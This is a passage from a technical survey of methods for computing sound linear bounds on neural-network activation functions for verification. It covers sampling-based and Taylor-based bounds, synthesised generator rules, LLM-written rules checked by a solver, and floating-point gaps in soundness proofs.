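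A constant that is too large only makes the proof take longer. If L₂ is four times too large, the cells at a point of contact have to be half as wide. The program can also compute new constants for each cell, which solves the problem with nearly straight functions. *Rigorous constraint satisfaction for sampled linear systems* (2016) does this when searching for a function's maximum, using interval bounds on the first and second derivatives as local Lipschitz constants.

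A constant that is too small can make the proof invalid. Estimating L₁ as the steepest slope between neighbouring samples is unsafe because that slope can never exceed the smallest valid constant and is usually below it. For example, suppose sin(πx) on [−0.5, 3.5] is divided into four cells. The centres are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the function is zero at all of them. The estimated constant and every threshold are therefore zero, and SOL accepts the line y = 0 plus the permitted shift as an upper bound on a function that reaches 1. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor would leave it at zero. With the true constant, π, the rate threshold is 3.14 and SOL would split the cells.

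*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli) makes a similar trade-off elsewhere in the verifier. It estimates the ranges of hidden neurons from samples to get tighter bounds, but, as the title indicates, the tightening is only probabilistic. Someone who has only estimated constants for an activation function can still run SOL to find a good candidate line, then use dReal to prove the bound.

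### Lines from a Taylor expansion

A program that can bound the second derivative can also produce linear bounds without fitting anything. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) take the tangent at the centre of the interval and bound the remainder, which is the difference between the function and the tangent. Adding the remainder's upper bound to the tangent gives an upper line, and adding its lower bound gives a lower line. If the second derivative stays between −M and M, the remainder stays between −Mδ²/2 and Mδ²/2, where δ is now half the width of the whole interval.

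The method works for any formula built from smooth elementary functions. For a composition h(g(x)), the program multiplies g's remainder by the slope of h at the centre and adds h's remainder. If h is convex on the range of its input, its tangent is a lower bound, so h's remainder is never below zero and the program only has to check the two ends of the range to find the largest value.

For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], the simple rule gives a remainder of ±0.2436. The two lines enclose an area of 2.19, compared with 0.71 for the best pair. They are loose because both must have the tangent's slope and because the rule uses the strongest curvature for the whole interval.

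On wide intervals, this method's bounds can be about as loose as those from decomposition. For Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], the Taylor lines enclose an area of 23.0 even with exact limits on the second derivative, compared with 23.8 for the composed lines and 5.9 for the best lines. But the remainder shrinks with the square of the interval's width, and splitting the interval also tightens the limits on the second derivative. After one split at x = 2, the area is 3.1 for the Taylor lines, 5.5 for the composed lines and 2.3 for the best lines.

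How tightly the program bounds the remainder makes a large difference. Streeter and Dillon (2022), in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*, present AutoBound, which avoids evaluating a long formula for the second derivative. It carries a short polynomial through the function's formula, operation by operation, and only the last coefficient is an interval. Their example is e^x/(x + 2) on [−1, 1], expanded around zero. AutoBound starts from tight bounds for the two parts:

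e^x lies in 1 + x + [0.368, 0.718]·x²

1/(x + 2) lies in 0.5 − 0.25x + [0.083, 0.25]·x²

It multiplies the two polynomials and collects every term of second or higher order into one interval, using the fact that x is between −1 and 1. The result is

0.5 + 0.25x + [−0.141, 0.697]·x².

Evaluating the second derivative directly with interval arithmetic gives [−2.64, 4.04] instead. Streeter and Dillon wanted quadratic bounds for optimisation, but these also give linear bounds because x² is between 0 and 1 on this interval. AutoBound's lines are 0.25x + 1.197 and 0.25x + 0.359, which enclose an area of 1.68, compared with 13.4 for the direct method. The best pair encloses 0.27, since this function is convex and its tangent and chord are optimal. AutoBound's bounds are therefore much tighter than those from plain interval arithmetic, but too loose to replace SOL's on an interval this wide.

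Mathiesen and colleagues also derive bounds without a bound on the second derivative, using only a Lipschitz constant. These bounds are two flat lines, f(m) ± L₁δ. For the sigmoid, the upper line would be at 1.34, higher than the function ever gets. SOL gets a sloping line with the same constant because it takes the slope from the samples and needs the constant only for the proof.

They use their method to prove that a neural network stays within a fixed distance of a known function, such as the equations of motion of a spacecraft. Like SOL, the method splits the regions where the lines are too loose. They compared it with an earlier method that gives the whole problem to dReal, on ten systems and networks with three layers of 64 neurons. The Taylor method completed all ten proofs, the slowest in 95 seconds. dReal finished two within the one-hour limit, and on one of these, a model of a water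 tank, it took 459 seconds while the Taylor method took 0.56. The speed-up doesn't carry over to LinSyn's proofs, which involve only a line and a single activation function and are much easier for dReal than proofs about an entire network and a nonlinear function.

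## Synthesising one rule for all intervals

LinSyn and SOL produce lines for one interval at a time, so a verifier has to run them again for every neuron of every image. LinSyn's larger test networks, which classify CIFAR-10 photographs, have 5,376 neurons, so a hundred images need more than half a million pairs of lines. At a hundredth of a second per pair, that takes about an hour and a half of processor time. An LSTM needs another 384 pairs for every word in its input. Paulsen and Wang say LinSyn is slower than decomposition mainly because of the linear-programming solver and dReal.

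A generator function avoids this work. *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) presents a program that synthesises one before anyone verifies a network and proves it sound for every interval in a fixed range.

### The condition and the two templates

For the upper line, the program needs two functions c and d such that

f(x) ≤ c(l, u)·x + d(l, u) whenever −10 ≤ l ≤ x ≤ u ≤ 10.

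All three variables are unknown, and the coefficients contain the activation function itself. For example, if c is the slope of Swish's chord, the inequality contains the sigmoid at three points and a division by u − l. For the lower line, the program works on −f, as SOL does.

A very flexible rule could give tight lines everywhere, but it would be hard to find and harder to prove. Paulsen and Wang noticed that hand-derived bounds always take one of two forms, the chord or a tangent, so they restrict the search to two templates, which are formulas with blanks to fill in:

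- chord: c = (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l) and d = f(l) − c·l + shift
- tangent: c = f′(t) and d = f(t) − c·t + shift, where t = g(l, u)

The chord template lacks only the shift, while the tangent template also needs a function g that chooses the point of contact.

For a smooth function of one input, this restriction does not make the bounds looser. By Biktairov and Deshmukh's theorem, the best upper line touches the function's hull at the centre of the interval. If the hull follows the function there, the line is a tangent. If the hull is straight there, the line is either the chord joining the two ends of the curve or a tangent that touches the curve between them. Any looseness therefore comes from a poor choice of template, an inaccurate g or the shift.

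### Dividing the intervals into boxes

No single template suits every interval. Picture each interval as a point in a plane, with l on the horizontal axis and u on the vertical one. The program divides this plane into square boxes and gives each box its own template. With l and u between −10 and 10 and boxes of side 0.25, there are 6,400 boxes, of which 3,160 contain only impossible intervals with u below l. (The paper numbers the rows and columns from 1, which would start the grid at −9.75 and end it at 10.25. They should start at 0.)

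To choose a template, the program samples intervals from the box, computes each one's chord, and looks for sample points where the function rises above the chord. If it finds no such points for more than half of the chords, it uses the chord template for the box. Otherwise it uses the tangent template. This test is crude but fast, and a bad choice can only loosen the bound, because the program proves soundness later.

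One example is Swish on the box with l from −1.5 to −1.25 and u from 5.25 to 5.5. The widest interval in the box is [−1.5, 5.5], on which decomposition did badly. For every interval in the box, the chord lies above Swish, so the upper rule uses the chord template and the lower rule uses a tangent. On [−1.5, 5.5], the upper rule gives 0.8216x + 0.9589, the best possible upper line.

### Learning the point of contact

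For each tangent box, the program samples intervals and uses a linear program like LinSyn's to find a nearly optimal line for each. It then searches numerically for a point t where the function has the same slope as this line. The search may find the wrong point, so the program keeps the example only if the constant term of the tangent at t is within 0.01 of the line's.

The best lower line for Swish on [−1.5, 5.5] is 1.063x − 0.370, which touches Swish near x = 1.66. Swish has the same slope near x = 3.69, but the tangent there has a constant of −0.323, so the check rejects that point. The check as printed lacks a minus sign. It compares the line's constant with f(t) + f′(t)·t, which is about 3.16 near x = 1.66, so it would reject the correct point too.

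On the remaining examples, the program fits a linear regression, g(l, u) = p·l + q·u + r, and a small network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons. It keeps whichever has the smaller average error. A larger model might predict t more accurately, but the soundness proof has to include g, so a complicated model would make the proof harder.

The point of contact t is easier to predict with a linear model than the coefficients c and d. Paulsen and Wang plotted their training examples and found that t depends almost linearly on l and u in most regions, while the slope c is highly nonlinear in the middle of the range. The midpoint rule explains part of this. Where the function is convex throughout the interval (for a lower bound) or concave throughout it (for an upper bound), the best point of contact is exactly (l + u)/2, which a linear regression can represent without error. The slope at that point is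 f′((l + u)/2), which is as nonlinear as f′.

Small errors in t also do less harm than small errors in predicted coefficients. On [0, 1] Swish is convex, and the best lower line is the tangent at 0.5. If the model returns 0.55, the line is still a tangent and therefore sound, and its height at the centre drops by only 0.0005. If a model predicted the coefficients and made the constant 0.05 too large, the line would cross Swish and have to be shifted down by 0.05. A line with predicted coefficients may also not touch the function anywhere, whereas a tangent always touches it before the shift.

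In the example box, the best point of contact doesn't depend on l at all. The best lower line passes through the right end of the curve, so only u matters, and t falls from 1.688 at u = 5.25 to 1.661 at u = 5.5. It is nearly linear in between, and a regression on exact examples gives approximately

g(l, u) = 2.2463 − 0.1064u.

On [−1.5, 5.5] this gives t = 1.6611 and the line 1.0632x − 0.3701, before any shift.

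### What the shift must cover

This line is sound, but the same rule must also work for the other intervals in the box. At u = 5.375 the regression returns 1.6744, to the right of the best point, 1.6743. The tangent there is a little too steep and rises 0.00004 above Swish at the right end. The program applies a single shift to the whole box, so it has to lower every line by the largest violation in the box.

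The effect is easier to see with a worse rule for t, so the table compares the regression with two simpler rules. The last column gives the height of the finished lower line on [−1.5, 5.5] at the centre, x = 2, where the best possible height is 1.756.

| Rule for t | Shift that [−1.5, 5.5] needs | Shift that the whole box needs | Final height at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (l + u)/2 | 0.102 | 0.119 | 1.642 |
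| always 1.675 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1.751 |
| 2.2463 − 0.1064u | none | 0.00004 | 1.756 |

The midpoint rule does badly here because Swish is not convex on the whole interval. The rule's worst case in the box is the interval [−1.25, 5.5], which determines the shift for all the others. The resulting bound is still far tighter than the lower line from decomposition, whose height at x = 2 is −0.795.

With larger boxes, more intervals would share the largest shift. If the boxes had side 1, the box containing [−1.5, 5.5] would need a shift of 0.175 under the midpoint rule. With one box for the whole plane, the shift would be 0.56, because of intervals such as [−5.2, 10]. The rule would then lower the line by 0.56 even on [0, 1], where the midpoint tangent is already the best possible line. Small boxes limit a large shift to similar intervals and let the program choose templates more precisely.

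### Bounding the violation with IbexOpt

Sampling can't establish the largest violation, so the program uses IbexOpt, a global optimiser for nonlinear functions. For the upper line, it maximises

Δ(l, u, x) = f(x) − c(l, u)·x − d(l, u),

with the shift in d set to zero, over every interval in the box and every x in the interval. Like dReal, IbexOpt prunes and splits regions using interval arithmetic. Ninin, in *Global Optimization Based on Contractor Programming*, describes the underlying library as one that also accounts for rounding errors.

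According to Ibex's documentation, IbexOpt minimises, so the user enters −Δ to find the maximum of Δ. It returns two numbers, uplo and loup, with the true minimum of −Δ between them. The shift must be −uplo, because loup is only the lowest upper bound found so far and a shift of −loup could be too small.

In the documentation's first example, the minimum is about −310 and the two ends differ by 0.31. IbexOpt reports success because this gap meets its default relative precision of 0.001, although it misses the default absolute precision of 10⁻⁷. For a violation of 0.119, the same relative precision adds at most about 0.0001 to the shift. For the chord template in the example box, the largest violation is zero, so the absolute precision applies and the shift is about 10⁻⁷.

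Implementations of the paper's method should restrict l and u to the box. The printed optimisation problem lets l, u and x all range from the box's smallest l to its largest u, which is −1.5 to 5.5 in the example. It therefore includes intervals outside the box, such as [1.66, 5.5], whose chord runs below Swish by up to 0.047. The chord rule would then include a shift of 0.047 that no interval in the box needs.

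### Why there is a minimum width

Interval arithmetic can't bound the chord's slope in boxes where l and u can be equal. If l and u both lie between 0 and 0.25, the true slope of any chord is between 0.5 and 0.63, because f(u) − f(l) shrinks along with u − l. But interval arithmetic treats the numerator and denominator as independent, which is known as the dependency problem. It therefore allows a numerator of up to 0.14 with a denominator of zero, so the slope is unbounded and IbexOpt would report an unbounded violation.

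Paulsen and Wang therefore require u − l to exceed 0.01. The slope's initial range, about −14 to 14, is still very wide, but it is finite, and splitting the box narrows it.

The proof doesn't cover narrower intervals, which can occur when the perturbation is very small or when branch and bound has split an interval many times. Paulsen and Wang don't specify what the verifier should do with them, but widening the interval is safe. For example, a line that is sound on [0.999, 1.01] is also sound on [1.003, 1.005]. The extra width loosens the bounds very little, since a Swish chord over an interval of width 0.011 is never more than 0.00001 from the curve. The box's shift still applies and may be larger than 0.00001.

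### Looking up the rule

At run time the verifier rounds l down and u up to the nearest multiple of 0.25. For [−1.3, 5.4] this gives −1.5 and 5.5, which identify the example box. A dictionary returns the box's template, and the verifier evaluates it with the exact values of l and u. The lookup time doesn't depend on the number of boxes. A search tree would also handle boxes of unequal size, but its lookup time would grow logarithmically with the number of boxes.

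Because the rounding goes outwards, the rounded interval contains every interval in the box. A simpler program could therefore store one finished line per box and prove it with x as the only unknown. Those lines would be sound but looser. For [−1.25, 5.25], the stored chord from [−1.5, 5.5] would be 0.13 higher at the centre than the interval's own chord. The templates avoid this loss, but they require a proof with three unknowns.

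### Outside the range

The synthesised rule doesn't apply if either end of an interval lies outside [−10, 10]. For these intervals, Paulsen and Wang have the verifier fall back on decomposition in their problem statement, but on dReal's interval bound propagation in the description of their experiments. Both fallbacks are sound but can be very loose. On [−10.5, 3], for example, a single pass of interval arithmetic over x·sigmoid(x) gives Swish a lower bound of about −10, although Swish never goes below −0.279.

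An interval that crosses the limit even slightly needs the fallback, so counting the neurons that need it helps show whether the rule caused a failed proof. Networks without robust training are the most likely to have such wide intervals. Doubling the range to [−20, 20] would move the limit but require four times as many boxes of the same size.

The method also requires a differentiable function with a finite Lipschitz constant. Swish, GELU and Mish qualify, but hard tanh, which LinSyn can bound, has corners where the tangent template is undefined. The templates cover only functions of one input. A rule for the products in an LSTM would depend on four interval endpoints instead of two, and an equally fine grid would have about 41 million boxes.

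### What the synthesis costs

Paulsen and Wang synthesised rules for five functions, including LiSHT, which is x·tanh(x), and AtanSq, which is arctan(x)² − x. The times are total processor time. The work divides easily among cores, so on the eight-core machine they used, the waiting time was roughly an eighth of each total.

| Function | Choosing templates (s) | Learning t (s) | Bounding violations (s) | Total (hours) | Boxes with the chord template |
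|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 81 | 1,762 | 20,815 | 6.3 | 45% |
| GELU | 104 | 2,113 | 45,504 | 13.3 | 57% |
| Mish | 96 | 2,052 | 38,156 | 11.2 | 45% |
| LiSHT | 83 | 1,650 | 61,910 | 17.7 | 46% |
| AtanSq | 85 | 1,701 | 18,251 | 5.6 | 38% |

Bounding the violations takes more than 90% of the time for every function. The length of the formula doesn't predict the running time, since LiSHT has one of the shortest formulas and took the longest. If the Swish figure covers both the upper and the lower rules, each template took about three seconds on average, hundreds of times as long as a typical pair of LinSyn bounds. Part of the reason is probably that an unshifted chord or tangent touches the function for every l and u, so the hardest points for interval arithmetic form a surface. A LinSyn proof has only one or two such points.

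Whether synthesis is worthwhile depends on how often the user needs the function. At a hundredth of a second per pair, LinSyn could produce about 2.3 million pairs of Swish bounds in the time synthesis takes, enough for roughly 420 images on the CIFAR-10 network or 870 on the smaller one for handwritten digits. LinSyn is therefore faster for a single test on a few dozen images. But the synthesised rule depends only on the activation function, so the user can apply it to every later Swish network without repeating the proof. Paulsen and Wang's code is available as *Artifact* (2022), a 1.8-gigabyte download with instructions for reproducing the results.

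## Having a language model write the rule and a solver check it

Paulsen and Wang's synthesised rules can use only chords and tangents, and they cover only inputs between −10 and 10. A language model could instead write the whole rule, including its division into cases, and a solver could then check it. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) presents a program that works this way, and *SAIL* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2026), published at PLDI, describes a revised version. The solver can check rules only for functions made of linear or polynomial pieces, so the researchers checked the rules for GELU, ELU and the sigmoid by hand. Their description of the GELU rule contains a mistake.

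### The language, the checker and the loop

The model writes its rules in ConstraintFlow, a small programming language for neural network verifiers. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) reports that a verifier takes a few dozen lines in this language instead of thousands in an ordinary library. Most of the rules are for DeepPoly, a form of bound propagation that keeps four bounds for each neuron: the two ends of an interval, a lower line and an upper line.

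The main example is HardSigmoid, a version of the sigmoid made of three straight pieces:

HardSigmoid(x) = 0 for x ≤ −3, (x + 3)/6 for −3 < x < 3, and 1 for x ≥ 3.

A rule for HardSigmoid takes l and u and returns the four bounds. For example, if u ≤ −3, it can return 0 for all four.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents the checker, ProveSound, which uses Z3 to search for numbers l ≤ x ≤ u at which one of the four bounds is false. If there are none, the rule is sound for every interval. The coefficients often contain a division by u − l, but multiplying through by u − l leaves polynomials, which Z3 can handle.

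One round of the program goes like this:

1. The prompt contains ConstraintFlow's grammar, an explanation of the four bounds, two worked examples and the name of the function. The model returns several candidate rules.
2. A validator looks for errors such as missing brackets and undefined names. If it finds one, a second model receives the error message and repairs the code. The program drops candidates that still fail after a fixed number of repairs.
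3. ProveSound checks the remaining candidates. If one is sound, the program returns it and stops.
4. Otherwise, the program computes a cost for each unsound candidate, which measures how badly it violates soundness. It adds the candidate with the lowest cost to the next prompt, together with its counterexamples.

When it ran out of attempts, the 2025 version returned its best unsound candidate and marked it as a failure. The 2026 version instead returns a trivially sound rule, such as constant lines at 0 and 1 for HardSigmoid. Gu and colleagues report that they never needed this fallback.

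### A rejected rule and an accepted one

The HardSigmoid rule that appears in both papers was rejected by ProveSound. The counterexample is x = 1.5 on [−4, 2], where the upper line is at −5/18, below the function's value of 3/4. For an interval that contains only the left corner, the upper line should be the chord k·x − k·l, with k = (u + 3)/(6(u − l)), but the candidate has l·k·x − k·l. Deleting the extra l would make the whole rule sound.

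The accepted rule in the same appendix is looser. When the interval contains both corners, its lines are the constants 0 and 1. For this case the rejected rule has

(x + 3)/(u + 3) ≤ HardSigmoid(x) ≤ (x − l)/(3 − l),

which is sound. On [−4, 4] these two lines enclose an area of 1.14, the smallest possible, compared with 8 for the constants. ProveSound was right to reject the candidate, but the program then had to rely on the language model to keep the good part. This can work. According to Gu and colleagues, the search with the model Llama 4 Maverick ended with sloping lines for this case.

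### Scoring an unsound rule

To compute the cost, the program samples inputs from each counterexample interval. At each sample, it measures how far the function's value lies outside the bounds and multiplies this distance by a weight. The cost is the largest product over all samples and intervals.

In the papers' example, an early candidate from Llama 4 Maverick uses the chord from (l, 0) to (u, 1) as both the upper and the lower line. On [−4, 4] this line is x/8 + 1/2. At the integers from −4 to 4, its distances from HardSigmoid are

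0, 0.125, 0.0833, 0.0417, 0, 0.0417, 0.0833, 0.125, 0.

The worst points are the corners, ±3. Their weight is 0.1139, so the interval scores 0.0142. The intervals [−5, 4] and [−5, 5] score 0.0230 and 0.0190, and the candidate's loss is the largest of the three scores, 0.0230.

The weights are meant to emphasise places where the function is steep. Each sample's weight is log(1 + e^s), where s is the size of the slope there, divided by the total for all samples. For HardSigmoid the emphasis is slight, since on [−4, 4] the weight is 0.114 on the slope and 0.101 on the flat parts. The division matters more, because every additional sample lowers all the weights. If the samples stay one unit apart, the same candidate is off by 0.485 on [−100, 100], almost four times its error on [−4, 4], but it scores only 0.0027, about a fifth of its score on [−4, 4].

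A low cost also doesn't mean the rule is easy to repair. Calculated the same way, the cost of the rejected rule with the extra factor is 0.20 on [−4, 2], nearly nine times that of the chord candidate. If both appeared in one round, the program would keep the chord candidate and discard the other rule, even though a single deletion would make that rule sound.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

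Gu and colleagues prove that if every refinement lowers the cost by more than a fixed amount λ, the search reaches cost zero, and hence a sound rule, after at most L₀/λ refinements, rounded up, where L₀ is the first candidate's cost. With the HardSigmoid candidate's cost of 0.0230 and the λ of 0.0001 used in the experiments, the limit is 230 refinements.

The theorem assumes the difficult part, that a language model will find a better rule if it is queried often enough. Nothing guarantees this, and the theorem doesn't estimate how likely it is. Without that guarantee, the theorem proves only that the number of successful refinements is limited. The search can also stop because the model produces nothing better.

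The proof also has a smaller flaw. It shows that the cost after the last step would be below zero and, since a cost can't be negative, concludes that the cost is zero. But this is a contradiction, so the assumption can't hold for that many steps. For example, if the current cost is 0.00005, even a perfect rule can't lower it by 0.0001. The program avoids this problem in practice because it accepts any rule that ProveSound proves, without first comparing costs.

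The theorem also concerns an ideal cost, computed over every input and every violating interval. The real program computes the cost from samples, so it can miss a violation that falls between them. A missed violation can't make the program accept an unsound rule as long as ProveSound checks the rule.

Whether models do find improvements therefore has to be tested. On HardSigmoid, GPT-5 succeeded without any counterexamples, GPT-4o needed a few rounds of feedback, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more. Without the cost feedback, Llama 4 Maverick's rules for several functions were mostly valid code but unsound. When the repair step was removed as well, the code was often invalid. This comparison seems to remove the counterexamples along with the cost, so it doesn't establish that the cost itself helps. The falling cost curves in the papers don't establish this either, because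 the program keeps a new candidate only if its cost is lower. Gu and colleagues repeated each task and reported the best run, so the results don't show how often the search fails.

### Results by function

ProveSound checked the rules for ReLU, ReLU6, HardTanh, HardSigmoid and HardSwish. ReLU6 is ReLU capped at 6, and HardTanh limits its input to the range from −1 to 1. HardSwish is x·HardSigmoid(x), so its middle piece is a parabola, which Z3 can handle. The other three functions contain exponentials or erf, which Z3 does not support.

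The table gives the range of results for the GPT-5 rules in the 2025 paper's full listing. Each percentage is the share of a network's correctly classified images that the verifier certified.

| Function | Who or what checked the rule | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ProveSound | 86–100% (7 networks) | 53–100% (13) |
| ReLU6 | ProveSound | 51–100% (11) | 31–49% (6) |
| HardTanh | ProveSound | 18–95% (4) | 29–85% (6) |
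| HardSigmoid | ProveSound | 21–100% (6) | 13–100% (6) |
| HardSwish | ProveSound | 16–27% (3) | 12% (1) |
| GELU | the researchers | 46–100% (10) | 53–100% (7) |
| ELU | the researchers | 14% (1) | none |
| Sigmoid | the researchers | none | none |

ConstraintFlow already had hand-derived rules for ReLU and HardTanh, and GPT-5 reproduced them. The synthesised rules certified exactly the same share on every network, and according to Gu and colleagues, they differ from the hand-derived ones only in how the code is written.

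There is no comparison for the other functions. Both papers say that no rule covering every interval existed for GELU, but Shi and colleagues had already derived one by hand for GenBaB. The model also had considerable help with the HardSwish rule, because the prompt includes functions that compute HardSwish's middle piece, x(x + 3)/6, and the slope and intercept of its chord.

The high percentages come from mild tests. On digits, each pixel could change by 0.005, about a sixth of the 8/255 that Kern and colleagues allowed. On CIFAR-10, only one pixel could change. The 2025 paper gives the size of that change as 0.8 and the 2026 paper as 8/255, which is 25 times smaller, yet six of the seven CIFAR-10 results in the summary table are identical. Perhaps the test stayed the same and only the reported size changed. Both papers report using the full test set, but the results look as if they come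 from 100 images or fewer, since 0.9787, for instance, is 46/47.

The summary table is also more favourable than the full listing. It includes a six-layer GELU network for CIFAR-10 with a result of 100%, but leaves out another with the same description and a result of 53%.

Gu and colleagues say one synthesis takes between a few seconds and a few hours. The slides for Gu, Singh and Singh's talk on *SAIL* give a maximum of about two hours. For GELU and ELU, these times exclude the proof, whereas Paulsen and Wang's 6 to 18 hours of processor time included it.

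### The mistake in the GELU rule

The published GELU rule has three cases:

| Interval | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| entirely negative | 0.5x | 0 |
| entirely positive | 0.5x | x |
| contains zero | 0.5x | the chord |

All of these lines are sound. GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), and Φ(x) lies between 0 and ½ for negative x and between ½ and 1 for positive x, which proves every entry except the chord. GenBaB also uses the chord for the same intervals.

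The mistake is in the other two bounds. Both papers wrongly call GELU monotonic and take its lowest and highest values from the ends of the interval. GELU decreases until about x = −0.75, where it reaches about −0.17, and then increases. The rule as described therefore gives a lower bound that is too high for every interval whose left end is below about −0.75. On [−3, 1], for example, it gives GELU(−3), which is about −0.004. On [−3, −1], the lower bound of −0.004 is above the upper bound of −0.159, so no number satisfies both.

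Soundness in these papers requires all four bounds to hold, so the rule as described is unsound. Evaluating GELU at −1, where it equals −0.159, would have exposed the mistake. ProveSound would catch the same mistake in a rule for HardSwish, which also dips below zero and equals −0.375 at x = −1.5.

The false value can lead to a false proof only if the verifier uses it. For example, the claim y > 0 is false for the neuron y = GELU(x) + 0.1 on [−3, 1], because y is about −0.07 at x = −0.75. A verifier that uses the interval gets y ≥ 0.096 and reports a proof. A verifier that substitutes the lower line gets y ≥ −1.4 and correctly does not report one.

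The prompt's example for affine steps takes the second route and uses numerical ranges only at the network's input. The false value would therefore never enter the calculation in a network that alternates affine steps with GELU. The GELU networks in the experiments have this structure, so their results are probably unaffected. The false value could cause errors when another nonlinear operation directly follows GELU. For example, the prompt's functions for multiplication use the lowest and highest values of both factors.

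The 2025 paper describes the GELU rule in a figure but doesn't print its code, and the 2026 paper repeats the description unchanged. The code could still be correct. The project is public on GitHub and Zenodo, so anyone planning to use the rule should check how it computes the lower and upper values. The lower value should be −0.17 if the interval contains GELU's minimum, and otherwise the smaller of the two endpoint values. The upper value should always be the larger endpoint value.

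Compilers rely on similar rules to decide which optimisations are safe. D'Antoni and co-authors write that unsound rules have made two major compilers, LLVM and GCC, translate programs incorrectly.

### Why a sound rule can stay loose

The cost function is zero for every sound rule, however loose, and the program stops at the first one it finds. The resulting GELU rule is loose. At x = 3, its lower line is at 1.5, while GELU is about 3.0. On [2, 4], its two lines enclose an area of 3.0, about 80 times the 0.0375 enclosed by the best pair.

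The rules for the other two hand-checked functions are loose as well:

- ELU is x for positive x and e^x − 1 otherwise. It is convex everywhere, so the best lines are always the chord and the midpoint tangent. The published rule uses the constant −1 as the lower line on negative intervals. On [−1, −0.5] this leaves about 33 times the necessary area.
- For the sigmoid, the rule in the 2025 paper returns the constants 0 and 1 whenever the interval contains zero. On [−1, 3.5] they enclose an area of 4.5, compared with 0.71 for the best pair. The 2026 paper no longer includes this rule.

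Gu and colleagues argue that the search indirectly favours tight rules, because the prompt shows a precise rule with several cases and the model's first attempts are often tight but unsound. Correcting those attempts step by step can then produce a rule that is both sound and tight. This is plausible for functions with straight pieces, where the right cases nearly determine the best lines. But the search stops once a rule is proved sound, so it would not replace 0.5x with a better line. The program could continue after the first proof and rank the sound rules by the area they leave between the bounds, which is easy to compute with the midpoint rule.

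## What a soundness proof leaves unproved

When dReal returns "unsat", it has proved an inequality between two formulas over the real numbers. But the deployed network runs compiled code on floating-point numbers with about seven or sixteen digits, and other programs pass the linear bound from the solver to the verifier. Anyone who has to accept or reject a bound should therefore check several things outside the solver's proof, most of which take minutes to check.

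### The function in the proof and the function in the network

The tanh approximation of GELU differs most from the exact function at x = ±2.70, where it is higher by about 0.00047. Near ±1.4 it is lower by about 0.00023. LinSyn's margin is only about 10⁻⁶, so a proof for one version can fail for the other.

For example, exact GELU and its tanh version both bend downward on [−2.7, −2], so the best lower line for each is its chord. If LinSyn proves that the tanh version's chord is a lower bound for the tanh version, that line equals −0.00889 at x = −2.7. Exact GELU equals −0.00936 there, so the proved line is above it.

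Evaluating the deployed activation at 2.7 shows whether it uses the exact formula, which gives 2.69064, or the tanh approximation, which gives 2.69111. PyTorch uses the exact formula, with erf, unless the user sets the option approximate to "tanh". If both versions are in use, the user can make every line sound for both by moving it outward by 0.0005. That is a tenth of the height LinSyn lost through a poor slope in the sigmoid example.

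The whole network can change in a similar way between training and verification. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that some export tools record only the operations executed in one run, so a branch skipped in that run is missing from the exported file. The meaning of an ONNX operator also depends on the version of the operator set. Running the exported file and the deployed network on the same few thousand inputs and comparing the scores can reveal such changes.

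### Rounding a coefficient

Rounding both coefficients of an upper line upward for storage can make the line unsound if the interval contains zero. For example, the chord of Swish on [−1.5, 5.5] has slope 0.8216075 and intercept 0.9587730. Rounded up to four decimals, it becomes 0.8217x + 0.9588. At x = −1.5, the rounded line has value −0.27375, which is below Swish's value of −0.27364. Because x is negative there, rounding up the slope lowers the line by 0.00014, while rounding up the intercept raises it by only 0.00003.

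Hongthong and Kearfott describe this failure and correct it in *Rigorous Linear Overestimators and Underestimators*. When the left end is closer to zero, as it is here, they round the slope up, add a correction to the intercept, and then round the intercept up too. The correction is the distance between neighbouring storable slopes times the distance from zero to the left end, here 0.0001 × 1.5. The intercept becomes 0.9590, and the line is sound again. When the right end is closer to zero, they round the slope down and calculate the correction from the right end.

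This is a case of outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example it raises the line by 0.0004 at the centre of the interval. With single-precision numbers, which have about seven digits, it would raise the line by less than 10⁻⁶. When a verifier applies outward rounding to a whole network, the slowdown is a bigger problem than the looser bounds, because ordinary fast matrix routines round to the nearest number.

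LinSyn and SOL can avoid the storage problem by rounding the coefficients first and then proving that the rounded line is sound. A generator function can't do this because it computes its coefficients at run time. The synthesised chord rule for this box has a shift of about 10⁻⁷. In single precision, numbers between 4 and 8 are 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding Swish's value at 5.5 can lower the chord by up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than the shift. A program that uses the rule should compute the coefficients in double precision and round them outward, or use a larger shift.

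Comparing the stored line with the proved one at both ends of the interval, in exact arithmetic, is a complete test of the stored coefficients. The difference between two lines is itself a line, so if the stored upper line is at or above the proved line at both ends, it is at or above the proved line everywhere in between.

### Rounding in the rest of the network

Each neuron adds up many products, and the result depends on the order of addition. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can change with the software library, the processor and the number of images in a batch.

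In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, even for interval arithmetic with outward rounding applied to a plain sum.

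They also tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and DeepPoly, on networks built to behave differently under different arithmetic. Every verifier certified some false claims. For one of these networks, accuracy on a graphics card varied between 0.1% and 98% when only the batch size changed. Earlier, Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute robustness claims by an exact verifier and to make an approximate one give incorrect results.

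β-CROWN is built on auto_LiRPA, and it failed in both single and double precision. Szász and colleagues count the CROWN methods among those that are theoretically sound. The introduction to auto_LiRPA's documentation lists the library's algorithms but gives no guarantee about rounding. The safest reading of an auto_LiRPA certificate is that it concerns the real-number network and that the user has to allow for rounding separately.

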